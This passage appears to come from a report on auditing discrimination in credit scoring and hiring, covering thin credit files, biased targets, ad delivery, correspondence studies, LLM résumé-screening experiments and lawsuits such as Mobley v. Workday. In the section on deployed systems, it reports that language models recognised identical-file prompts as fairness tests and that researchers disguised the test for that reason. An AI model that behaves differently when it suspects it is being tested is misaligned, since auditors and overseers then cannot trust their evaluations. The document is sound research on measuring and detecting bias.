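| Residents of low-income neighbourhoods | Almost 30% | 15% |
| Residents of upper-income neighbourhoods | 4% | 5% |

The bureau has since corrected the national totals. Kambara and Luce (2025) explain in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* that the original data lacked records containing only deferred student loans, debt collections or closed accounts. Adding them cut the estimated share of adults with no record in 2010 from 11.0% to 5.8%. But most of the added records had no score, so the share of adults without a score fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%. By 2020, 2.7% of adults had no record and another 9.8% had a record but no score.

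The correction does not include new figures by race or income, so the "no credit record" column above is still too high overall, and it is unclear whether the error was larger for some groups than for others. The 2015 study also merged Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people into "Other".

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked individual credit records to census and tax data, so it did not need to estimate race from neighbourhoods. Among 35-year-olds in 2020, 96% of white people had a credit score, compared with 95% of Asian, 93% of Black and Hispanic, and 89% of Native American people. These gaps are smaller than the older figures suggest, and the largest is for Native American people, whom the CFPB merged into "Other". But the data covers only people with Social Security numbers whom the Census Bureau could identify, which excludes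 many migrants.

Bakker and colleagues found much larger differences in the scores themselves. The median score was 139 points lower for Black people than for white people, but only 79 points lower among people with mortgages. People with low scores are less likely to apply for a mortgage or get one, so mortgage data understates the gap in the whole population.

### Thin files and noisy scores

A person with a "thin" credit file, one with few accounts or a short history, may have a score that predicts little. Blattner and Nelson (*How Costly is Noise?*, 2021) examined this problem using credit reports for 50 million anonymised people, linked to property and marketing records. They had to infer race from names and addresses. Because they combined all racial and ethnic minorities into one category, their results do not show which minorities the problem affects most.

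The area under the curve (AUC) measures a credit score's accuracy as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen person who will repay above a randomly chosen person who will default. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUC of 1. Among mortgage applicants, the AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% lower for minorities than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

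The scoring model did not seem to cause the gap. Blattner and Nelson built their own models from up to 219 pieces of credit-report data, then tried training a separate model for each group and giving smaller groups more weight. Neither change meaningfully narrowed the gap.

Differences in the credit files explained more of the gap in accuracy. Thin files, past defaults and little variety in loan types together accounted for about half of it. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. One or two old missed payments can also do outsized damage in a thin file, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the study.

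Adjusting the cut-off cannot supply the missing information. In the following example, with made-up figures, each group has 100 applicants, 80 of whom would repay, but the score is less accurate for group B.

| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Rejected, would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 72 | 4 | 8 |
| Group B, same cut-off | 56 | 8 | 24 |
| Group B, lower cut-off | 64 | 12 | 16 |

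With the same cut-off, the lender approves 76% of A and 64% of B, an impact ratio of 0.84. Lowering the cut-off for B raises its approval rate to 76% and the ratio to 1.00. But the lender still rejects twice as many reliable applicants from B as from A, and three times as many of B's borrowers default, which damages their credit records. Blattner and Nelson did not test different cut-offs, but any score that ranks one group less accurately creates this trade-off.

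In an economic model of mortgage lending, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of other applicants. Making credit scores equally precise across groups raised the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. The approval rate for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also revealed which applicants were likely to default. These estimates depend on simplifying assumptions, such as perfect competition between lenders.

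Thin files can also perpetuate themselves. A rejected applicant loses a chance to build the record that the next lender will want to see.

### Why nobody knows who would have repaid

Lenders learn whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. Suppose a lender approves 100 of 200 applicants from a group, and 90 of them repay. If none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the lender wrongly rejected nobody. If all of them would have, it wrongly rejected 100 of 190 reliable applicants, or 53%. A test of equal error rates requires a single figure for wrongful rejections, so an auditor who reports one must assume something about how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

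A common shortcut is to drop rejected applicants and test the score only on borrowers. But lenders do not approve people at random, so the score's accuracy among borrowers may differ from its accuracy among all applicants.

Blattner and Nelson checked whether rejected mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity credit over the next two years. More than 90% of applicants had some form of credit on their report, but the method cannot cover people with no credit.

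The researchers also used the timing of government examinations to estimate default rates among borderline applicants. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators periodically examine whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks lend more freely just before an examination. If a bank makes ten extra loans at that point and three default, the default rate among borderline applicants is about 30%. In the data on refinanced mortgages, the rate was 6.9% for borderline minority borrowers and 6.3% for other borderline borrowers.

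Rates this close are no evidence that banks held minority applicants to a higher standard. But in the model, lenders mistakenly rejected more minority applicants because those applicants' scores were noisier. A lender can therefore pass a test for prejudice even when its data puts a group at a disadvantage.

Even with good data on repayment, two tests of a credit score's fairness can give opposite results. Bakker and colleagues had data on late payments on any kind of account. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind within four years, compared with 47% of white people, so the score made Black borrowers look safer than they were. But among people who did not fall behind, Black people's scores were 71 points lower on average, so reliable Black borrowers looked riskier than equally reliable white ones. When groups repay at different rates, no imperfect score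 can satisfy both tests.

### Lending on Native American reservations

Lenders in Arizona denied 32% of mortgage applications from Native Americans in 2023, compared with 8% from white people, according to Axios' *32% of Native American mortgage applications were denied in Arizona* (2024). The most common reason for denying Native American applicants was a lack of credit history. People on reservations often have less access to banks, so they have fewer chances to build a credit history.

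Denial rates show only part of the problem because they leave out people who never apply. The Housing Assistance Council, a rural housing organisation, calculated that just over 60% of all US mortgage applications in 2015 led to a loan, compared with 32% of Native Americans' applications on reservation land, about half the rate. But lenders made 22.3 loans per 1,000 US residents and only 1.9 per 1,000 Native American residents of reservations, less than a tenth as many.

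These figures imply about 37 applications per 1,000 people nationally and about six per 1,000 on reservations, so most of the gap arose before any lender made a decision. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because some small rural lenders do not have to report their loans.

One cause of exclusion is that the federal government holds much tribal land in trust, so a lender cannot take it as ordinary collateral. Richardson's *Native American and Hawaiian Lending*, an analysis of 2024 data for an advocacy group, reports that people who identify only as Native American make up 10.0% of New Mexico's population but received 2.5% of its home loans.

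In Oklahoma, the result of such a comparison depends heavily on how Native Americans are categorized. People who identified only as Native American made up 8.4% of the population and received 8.8% of loans, which looks fair. Multiracial Native Americans made up 8.8% of the population but received 0.6% of loans. Some of them may have reported one race on the loan form and several in the census, which would inflate the first group's share of loans and reduce the second's. Combining the two groups avoids this problem. Together they made up 17.2% of the population and received 9.4% of loans.

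Native Americans who do get a home loan tend to pay more for it than White borrowers. The Minneapolis Fed's *Native Americans pay more to finance home purchases than White borrowers* draws on about 4.5 million loans from 2018 to 2021. The underlying study, *The Unequal Costs of Native American Homeownership*, attributes most of the price gap to loans secured by the home but not the land beneath it. Differences in credit scores and loan amounts did not explain the gap. An auditor who compared prices only within each type of loan would miss most of the gap.

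### Who hears about a job

Employers often advertise jobs on social media, where an algorithm decides which users see each advert. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for several kinds of job and targeted the same broad audience each time. The audience reached was 85% female for supermarket cashier adverts and 90% male for lumber worker adverts. Facebook had predicted who would respond to each advert and shown it to them.

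Price can have a similar effect. For *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran an advert for science and technology careers in 191 countries. It reached over 20% more men than women, apparently because advertisers compete more for women's attention, which makes women more expensive to reach. An algorithm designed to get the most views for the money will then show the advert to more men, even if nobody intended it.

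A job advert's audience might be skewed because more people in one group are qualified. To rule that out, *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) paired jobs that needed similar qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women. One pair was delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a more male audience than the Instacart advert, but LinkedIn did not.

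In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in a non-binding ruling that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. An employer's bias audit would not normally cover who is shown an advert, because the advertising platform owns that algorithm.

Older recruitment methods can be just as selective. *A broader view of discrimination* cites an observational study of firms with mostly white workforces, in which recruiting through employee referrals reduced the probability of hiring a Black worker by nearly 75% compared with advertising in a newspaper.

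### Filters and unfinished assessments

Recruitment software often lets an employer automatically reject applications that lack a qualification, show a gap in employment or disclose a criminal record. If this filter runs before the scoring tool, the people it rejects never receive a score, so an audit of the scores leaves them out. Local Law 144 may not cover the filter if a person set its rules.

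*Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) describes these filters, drawing partly on a survey of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Nearly half of the companies rejected candidates for middle-skill jobs who had been out of work for more than six months. About 88% of the executives agreed that their screening excluded qualified candidates for high-skill jobs for not matching the exact criteria. These figures reflect executives' impressions rather than counts of rejected applicants, and they predate current AI screening tools.

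Newer experiments give stronger evidence of how employers respond to such applicants, but they don't measure how many the software rejects. *Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps* (Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that sent about 9,000 applications to British employers. Résumés that hid a gap by listing the number of years in each job instead of the dates received about 15% more callbacks than résumés that showed the gap. Parents and carers are especially likely to have gaps, so an employer that filters on dates may exclude many women before an audit by sex begins.

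In *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record* (2023), Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman surveyed businesses on a US staffing platform. Only 39% were willing to accept workers with a record, but more than half were willing if the platform offered insurance or checked only the past year of their records. So some employers exclude everyone with a record to manage a risk they could handle with a narrower measure.

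Disabled applicants may start an assessment but be unable to finish it. A game may not work with a screen reader, a timer may leave too little time for someone who types with one hand, or video-interview software may fail to recognize a deaf candidate's speech. Several disabled applicants have brought legal complaints over such tools.

Suppose 100 disabled people start an assessment, 40 cannot complete it, and the tool selects 30 of the other 60. If it also selects half of the non-disabled applicants who finish, an audit of completed assessments would report an impact ratio of 1.00. But the tool selected only 30% of the disabled people who started, so if every non-disabled applicant finished, the ratio among people who started would be 0.60.

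### When the target is biased

A hiring model learns to predict a measure of success, called its target. If the target is biased, the model can repeat the bias, and an auditor who checks its predictions against the target may find no errors.

Hiring models are often trained to predict managers' ratings. Suppose a company employs 100 people from each of two groups, and half of each group does the job well. Managers give good ratings to all 50 good workers in group A, to only 30 of the 50 in group B, and to nobody else. A model learns to predict these ratings perfectly.

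| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers | 50 | 50 |
| Good ratings from managers | 50 | 30 |
| Recommendations from the model | 50 | 30 |
| Errors when ratings are the standard | 0 | 0 |
| Good workers whom the model rejects | 0 | 20 |

An auditor who compared error rates or calibration would find no difference between the groups, because both calculations assume the ratings are correct. Selection rates are calculated without the ratings, so the impact ratio would still be 0.6. But the employer could cite the model's perfect accuracy as evidence that it was job-related.

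This can happen even if the managers aren't prejudiced. A saleswoman may sell less because the company gave her a poorer territory, or because childcare prevents her from attending evening events with clients. Her rating may accurately record her sales, but it reflects structural marginalisation as well as ability. A model trained on such ratings will carry that disadvantage over to applicants who resemble her.

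Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, distinguish between data that misrepresents reality because of inequality and data that accurately records an unjust reality. One of their examples is an algorithm that Austria's public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. It gave negative weight to being a woman, having care responsibilities and holding non-European citizenship. The service reserved its support for people with medium chances, between 25% and 66%, because it expected those above that range to find jobs without help and those below it to fail even with help.

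Those predictions could have been accurate because employers discriminate, so comparing them with later employment might have revealed nothing wrong. The harm came from withholding help from the people with the lowest chances of finding work, when the agency could have used the same predictions to give them more help.

An auditor should therefore test the target as well as the model. If managers' ratings differ between groups, the auditor can check whether anonymously graded work samples show the same difference. If results depend on territory, shifts or equipment, the auditor should compare people who had similar ones. These checks still miss people the employer never hired, because they have no ratings.

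### Tests an auditor can add

The simplest additional test compares applicants with the people who could have applied:

representation ratio = group's share of applicants ÷ group's share of eligible people

In the opening example, B made up half of the qualified people but only 80 of the 480 applicants, or 16.7%, so its representation ratio is 0.33. The Supreme Court accepted the reasoning behind this test in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, a rule that would have excluded about 41% of American women and less than 1% of men. The Court accepted national figures because women who knew they were too small might not have applied.

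The hard part is deciding who is eligible. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), Black teachers made up 3.7% of a suburban St. Louis district's hires over two years, compared with 15.4% of teachers in the area if the city was included and 5.7% if it was not. The shortfall looked large or small depending on the area chosen, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider which area was appropriate. An auditor should publish results for several plausible benchmarks, and should not count people as eligible merely because they live nearby.

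Counting people at every stage shows where a group drops out. The next table adds two stages to the opening example. Each percentage is the share of people who continued from the previous stage.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advert | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Started the application | 500 of 800 (62.5%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.80 |
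| Finished it | 400 of 500 (80%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Selected | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 1.00 |

Multiplying the values in the last column gives 0.20, the overall ratio among qualified people. The employer should look first at the advert and the application form, because changing the selection algorithm would not help people excluded before it runs.

A platform can run the first of these checks itself. In a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to compare the people who saw a housing advert with the people who were eligible to see it, and to narrow differences in sex and estimated race between the two groups. It later did the same for job and credit adverts.

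For the later stages, employers need to record every failed or abandoned assessment and the point where it ended. They can collect race and sex at the start of the application instead of the end, so that they also have this data for people who give up. The Americans with Disabilities Act makes it harder to collect disability status this way, but employers can still count technical failures and requests for adjustments, and test the assessment with disabled volunteers before using it.

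Lenders can count the applications that their systems could not score and report what happened to them. They could also approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. This would provide evidence about wrongful rejections, but some of the loans would fail, harming both lender and borrower.

### Whether lenders and employers should answer for this

Lenders can reasonably object that they did not create thin credit files or decide how the government holds tribal land, and employers can object that they did not segregate the schools. Bakker and colleagues' results support part of this objection. By age 25, about 69% of Black people had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, compared with 31% of white people. More than a decade of income data explained only 30% of the overall racial gap in repayment, and where people grew up had a large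 effect. Lenders cannot change where an applicant grew up, and lending to people who are unlikely to repay can leave them worse off.

The objection is much weaker when the exclusion results from the organisation's own choices. An employer chooses whether to recruit through referrals, reject people with employment gaps or use a game that blind applicants cannot play. *A broader view of discrimination* classes such practices as organisational rather than structural, because a single organisation can find and change them. US credit law has also long treated discouraging people from applying as discrimination, although the CFPB narrowed that rule in 2026.

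Lenders also have a commercial reason to look for excluded people. In Blattner and Nelson's model, nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people who had been rejected even though lending to them made economic sense. A lender that found such applicants would gain customers without lowering its standards.

Measuring a gap does not have to mean blaming an organisation for causes outside its control. Fahimi and colleagues argue that when accurate data reflects an unjust society, the response has to be social or political. On the reservations, six people per 1,000 apply for a mortgage, compared with 37 nationally, so changing a lender's cut-off will help few people there. But Congress and tribal governments can change the rules on using trust land as collateral, and regulators can press banks to open branches nearby.

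## Detecting discrimination without group statistics

An auditor who cannot calculate a group's selection rate can still look for discrimination. Researchers can send employers applications that differ in one detail, or give a language model the same résumé under different names. Rejected applicants can complain or sue, and people who have struggled with a tool can describe what happened. Most of these methods need no group labels for real applicants, but each works much better for some groups than for others.

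### Matched applications

In a matched-application experiment, often called a correspondence study, researchers invent applicants with comparable résumés, assign a trait such as race at random, and compare how many in each group hear back from employers. Because the assignment is random, a gap too large to be luck must come from how employers reacted to the trait. Such a gap is evidence of disparate treatment, not disparate impact.

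The largest American example is the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used as a comparison for the pymetrics data. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 companies between 2019 and 2021, covering up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company. They sent four pairs of applications for most jobs. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They also varied other traits at random.

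| Trait | Signal on the application | Effect on the chance that the employer made contact |
|---|---|---|
| Race | First and last name | 2.1 percentage points lower for Black names |
| Sex | First name | No significant average gap |
| Age | Date of birth and graduation year | 0.6 points lower for people over 40 |
| Sexual orientation | Membership of an LGBTQ school club | No significant gap |
| Gender identity | "They/them" under the name | No significant gap |

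In one experiment, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.92. That ratio would satisfy the four-fifths rule in a bias audit. The experiment is stronger evidence of discrimination than an audit because, apart from race, the applicants differed only by chance, so their qualifications cannot explain the gap.

Companies differed widely in ways the averages did not show. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated against Black applicants, and the worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the average gap by sex was close to zero.

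The results for sexual orientation and gender identity are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they appear. Only about 3,400 applications listed gender-neutral pronouns. By a rough calculation, a sample that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a penalty of about 2 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a penalty half as large as the one for Black names.

Experiments with invented applicants are also limited to traits that a résumé can show. Researchers can signal a disability by mentioning a disability organisation, but an invented applicant cannot struggle with a timed game or have a voice that video software misinterprets. When a company required a personality test, Kline and colleagues submitted answers designed to pass, so their experiment could not have detected bias in assessments like those of pymetrics.

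Names do not reliably identify members of some groups. *Making the Elite* (2022), a study of graduate recruitment in India, points out that people of different castes share surnames such as Singh, Verma and Das. It argues that employers mostly learn an applicant's caste at the personal interview. If so, a test using matched résumés could show no gap even where interviewers discriminate.

Testing with invented applicants hardly works for credit scoring, because an invented borrower has no credit record and making a false statement on a loan application can be a federal crime. Testers can compare how a lender's staff answer enquiries from Black and white customers, but they rarely reach the stage where the algorithm evaluates an application.

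### Language models and different names

Employers now use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read résumés. Researchers can test the same models thousands of times without involving an employer.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design of Kline and colleagues for 14 models. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. Only pairs with different answers affect the result:

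gap = (pairs where only the white name advances − pairs where only the Black name advances) ÷ all pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points ((953 − 443) ÷ 24,024). None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and after correction for multiple testing, seven favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points. The 2023 model also favoured men, while most of the newer ones favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. An employer that changes its model may therefore reverse its bias, and an audit of the old model would not reveal the change.

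In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on loan applications, résumés and medical cases. They presented 12 files of each kind under 40 names that suggested white, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. The models rated the files, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. The models approved 56% of the loan files, with no detectable gap between groups. The loan rankings were less conclusive, because the test could have missed a penalty smaller than about 0.13 of a position.

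These results suggest that recent models seldom penalise Black or female names in simple tests. They are much less reassuring about discrimination based on characteristics that New York's audits omit.

### Age, disability and caste

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested age, race and sex together. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two candidates, and the model had to choose one to interview. The researchers wrote eight versions of one candidate, one for each combination of race (Black or white), sex (male or female) and age (under 35 or over 45). They used ten freely downloadable models, small enough to run on a single graphics chip.

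All ten models chose older candidates less often than younger ones, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. The researchers called a candidate systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person most of the time. That happened to 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, mainly because of age. An audit by race and sex alone would have missed the largest disparity.

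Part of the age gap may come from the study's design. Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation date, so older candidates had the same experience as younger ones but more unexplained years since graduation. An employer might be reacting to what looks like a weaker record rather than to age. Real older applicants usually have longer work histories, although many also have gaps.

They also compared the finished models with versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. This training made models better at matching skills to jobs, but it increased the age penalty in eight of the ten. The share of all candidates who were systemically excluded rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, mostly because the models agreed more about who was qualified.

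In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) asked five small models from 2024 to choose among three candidates with the same name, race, sex and qualifications. One candidate said they had a disability, another said they did not, and the third declined to answer. Across 16 occupations, every model most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. One model's stated reason was that this candidate had "built a career without needing accommodations". The paper gives significance tests but shows the size of the preference only in charts.

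The prompt made that preference more likely to appear because it required the model to pick one candidate and stated that all three were equally qualified, so the candidates differed only in their disability answers. When Vohra and Ravikiran let models declare a tie between identical files, the models always did. Employers are also supposed to keep answers to disability questions away from whoever makes the decision. The experiment is a good reason never to give those answers to a language model, but it does not show how often employers do so.

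The evidence on caste is mixed. *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) found that models were more likely to shortlist résumés with names from dominant castes. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on résumés for 14 jobs, comparing surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (the official categories for historically disadvantaged groups) with other surnames. It found no significant overall difference.

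Individual scores still differed sharply. One model gave the same weakened résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, although the full version had scored 85 under both names. Only Nadar was on the disadvantaged list. But Roy and colleagues also found large gaps in the opposite direction, and they picked these cases out of thousands of scores afterwards. The cases show that a name can change a result unpredictably, which is a problem for the applicant even if no caste loses on average.

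A test by surname can also fail because the model can't infer caste from the names used. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that models infer caste well from surnames such as Paswan and Chamar, but that the names of village leaders in Rajasthan lack consistent caste markers. Finding no gap among such names would be weak evidence that a model doesn't discriminate by caste.

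Examining traits in combination can reveal bias that an audit of one trait at a time misses. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an audit by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 randomised résumés. In that audit, leading models at the time gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women.

None of these experiments varied migrant status. Researchers could vary it by changing the country where an applicant earned a degree or by adding a line about a work permit, though a foreign degree may also affect how an employer judges the applicant's qualifications.

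### From a test prompt to a deployed system

These experiments tested models, not products that employers were using. A real screening system may add its own instructions, filters and cut-offs, and may remove personal details before a résumé reaches the model. The specialised hiring model in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) receives résumés with such details already removed, so changing the name would not affect its output.

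Masking a name does not remove other clues to a candidate's caste. The India Forum article *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* gives the example of a candidate who attended a private school in South Delhi and whose father's profession is "business". That candidate is more likely than average to be upper caste. A name-swap test keeps such details the same for everyone, so it cannot detect a penalty based on them.

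An audit's findings can also depend on whether auditors ask the model for a score or a yes-or-no decision. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, which lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5. When asked for a yes-or-no decision, the same model shortlisted both versions every time. A yes-or-no test that misses the loss of three required qualifications may also miss bias, which could still hurt applicants when an employer ranks them by score.

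The order in which candidates are listed can have as much effect as their names. In the rankings that Vohra and Ravikiran collected, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any demographic difference they measured. By contrast, the models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Auditors who always listed one group first could mistake an order effect for discrimination.

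Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what earlier requests had been for. The models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when the candidates had identical files but different names, and only 2% of the time when the files varied in quality. The researchers therefore based their ranking results on the version with varied files, which disguised the test.

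A vendor could avoid most of these problems by running matched résumés through its own system, using its customers' instructions and cut-offs. It would not need to know any real applicant's race, age or disability.

### The applicant who changed her birth date

An applicant can occasionally run a matched test alone. In 2022 the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company rejected one applicant who gave her real date of birth. She reapplied with a more recent date of birth and an otherwise identical application, and the company offered her an interview.

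The EEOC said that iTutorGroup had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The company denied wrongdoing and settled in 2023 for $365,000, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement could not establish that existing discrimination law covers AI hiring tools, although *Pramana* (2026), a technical paper on verifying the claims of AI agents, says the case did. The alleged software also didn't need AI, since a fixed age limit would have been enough.

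A single pair of applications was persuasive because a fixed rule always gives identical applications the same answer. One pair would prove little about a less predictable process. Employers in the experiment by Kline and colleagues contacted 24% of applicants. If each response had been independent, two identical applications would have received different responses 36% of the time.

### Mobley v. Workday

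Derek Mobley's lawsuit concerns a hiring tool whose workings applicants cannot see. He sued in February 2023, after more than 100 rejections, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Some rejections allegedly came within hours of an application, which made him and the other plaintiffs suspect that no person had read the application. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have indicated his race.

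A long run of rejections is not strong evidence of discrimination on its own. If the decisions were independent, someone with a 2% chance of success in each of 100 applications would have a 13% chance of being rejected all 100 times. Mobley needed information about how the software treated other people, and only Workday and its customers had it.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she preliminarily certified a nationwide age claim, which allowed applicants over 40 to be notified of the case and join it. More than 15,000 joined.

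In a further ruling on 22 June 2026, the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its headquarters there (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, so the ruling does not show whether the software disadvantaged them.

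In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent whole classes of applicants. A class normally includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out, while the existing age claim covers only people who chose to join. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarises both filings, sets out the company's main arguments:

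- Employers make the hiring decisions, and each one chooses which features to switch on.
- For most of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that the challenged features ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as at nearly 500 that had not.

Comparing employers is sensible, but the plaintiffs' accounts are too crude for this. Most applications fail at any employer, so two sets of employers could both produce long lists of rejections even if one rejected older people much more often. A proper comparison would need rejection rates by age. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse ages. The data Workday handed over does not contain them, and a lawsuit cannot force a company to disclose data it never stored.

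Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The rulings cover only which claims may continue and who may be told about them. Workday denies the allegations and says that its technology considers job qualifications and not protected traits.

### The Intuit and HireVue complaint

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed a complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked at the software company Intuit. She had applied for a promotion that required a video interview on HireVue's platform. The complaint alleges that Intuit refused her request for a human captioner, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". It also alleges that automated speech recognition works less well for deaf people and for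 speakers of some Native American varieties of English.

Both companies rejected the complaint. HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment in that interview. If that is true, part of the complaint concerns a tool that never scored her, but refusing her a captioner could still have been unlawful.

A bias audit is very unlikely to report results for deaf Indigenous women like her. But one person's account in a complaint can be enough to show that an employer refused an adjustment, because that claim does not depend on how anyone else fared, though a single account cannot show how often such refusals happen.

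### Who gets to complain

To challenge a hiring tool as discriminatory, a rejected applicant must know that the employer used it, have a reason to suspect that it discriminates, and be able to pursue a case. Few laws require employers to disclose these tools. New York City's law requires notice ten business days in advance, but only for the tools it covers. Lenders must give rejected borrowers specific reasons, which is more than most job applicants receive. But a reason such as "insufficient credit history" does not show how the lender treated other people.

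The three cases above began with unusual clues: a reapplication that succeeded, rejections that arrived suspiciously fast, and written feedback that seemed absurd. But someone an algorithm ranks 400th out of 500 usually gets a polite email or no answer.

Other obstacles further limit who brings a claim. Applicants generally have 180 or 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC, depending on the state. A lawsuit can then take years, and Mobley's is nearly four years old and has not reached trial. A worker on a temporary visa may worry that a complaint will endanger the next job offer, and a person with a criminal record may have no federal claim.

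These obstacles multiply. If members of one group are twice as likely as members of another to learn about the tool, twice as likely to suspect it of discriminating and twice as likely to find a lawyer, they will be eight times as likely to bring a case, even if the tool harms both groups equally. The number of complaints from a group is therefore a poor guide to how often a tool discriminates against that group.

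Regulators could compensate by investigating without a complaint, but the EEOC seldom does. Kline and colleagues report that between 2016 and 2019 its commissioners filed an average of 13 discrimination charges a year on their own initiative, and the agency opened 138 investigations a year into age or equal-pay violations without a complaint.

### Interviews, participatory audits and incident reports

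Interviews can reach people who appear in no company's records. A blind person who abandoned a game-based test can explain where it became unusable, and a migrant can describe a form that would not accept a foreign qualification. Researchers can discover such a barrier with a much smaller sample than a significance test usually needs. If the barrier affects one in ten members of a group, a random sample of 20 members has an 88% chance of including at least one person who has met it.

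A small sample is still likely to miss rare problems. If a barrier affects one person in a hundred, 20 interviews have an 18% chance of uncovering it. People who agree to an interview are rarely a random sample. They may have had worse experiences than most or belong to an organisation that encouraged them to speak, so an interviewer should not use their answers to estimate how common a problem is. Participants also usually cannot tell whether an algorithm or a person rejected them.

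In a participatory audit, members of an affected group help decide what to test and what counts as harm. This can expose problems that selection rates miss. Part of the design of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) started from complaints by Dalit scholars and activists, though the study was not described as participatory. (Dalits are people whom the caste system treated as "untouchable".) The centre asked three chatbots to polish professional biographies containing the word "Dalit" and checked whether they kept the word or removed it to sound neutral. Removing it might strip out part of an applicant's chosen identity even if the applicant still got the job.

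Participants can identify what to measure, but they seldom have access to a vendor's system or data, so the audit depends on public versions of a tool or on the company's cooperation. It also favours communities that already have organisations, and participants give up time but may gain nothing if the company ignores the result.

Incident reports cover only failures that somebody has already noticed. The best-known example in hiring is a 2018 Reuters story about an experimental résumé tool at Amazon, which had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". The information came from people who had worked on the tool, and no rejected applicant could have discovered it. Amazon said that its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The story was good evidence that a model can learn such a rule, but it did not show that anyone was denied a job because of it.

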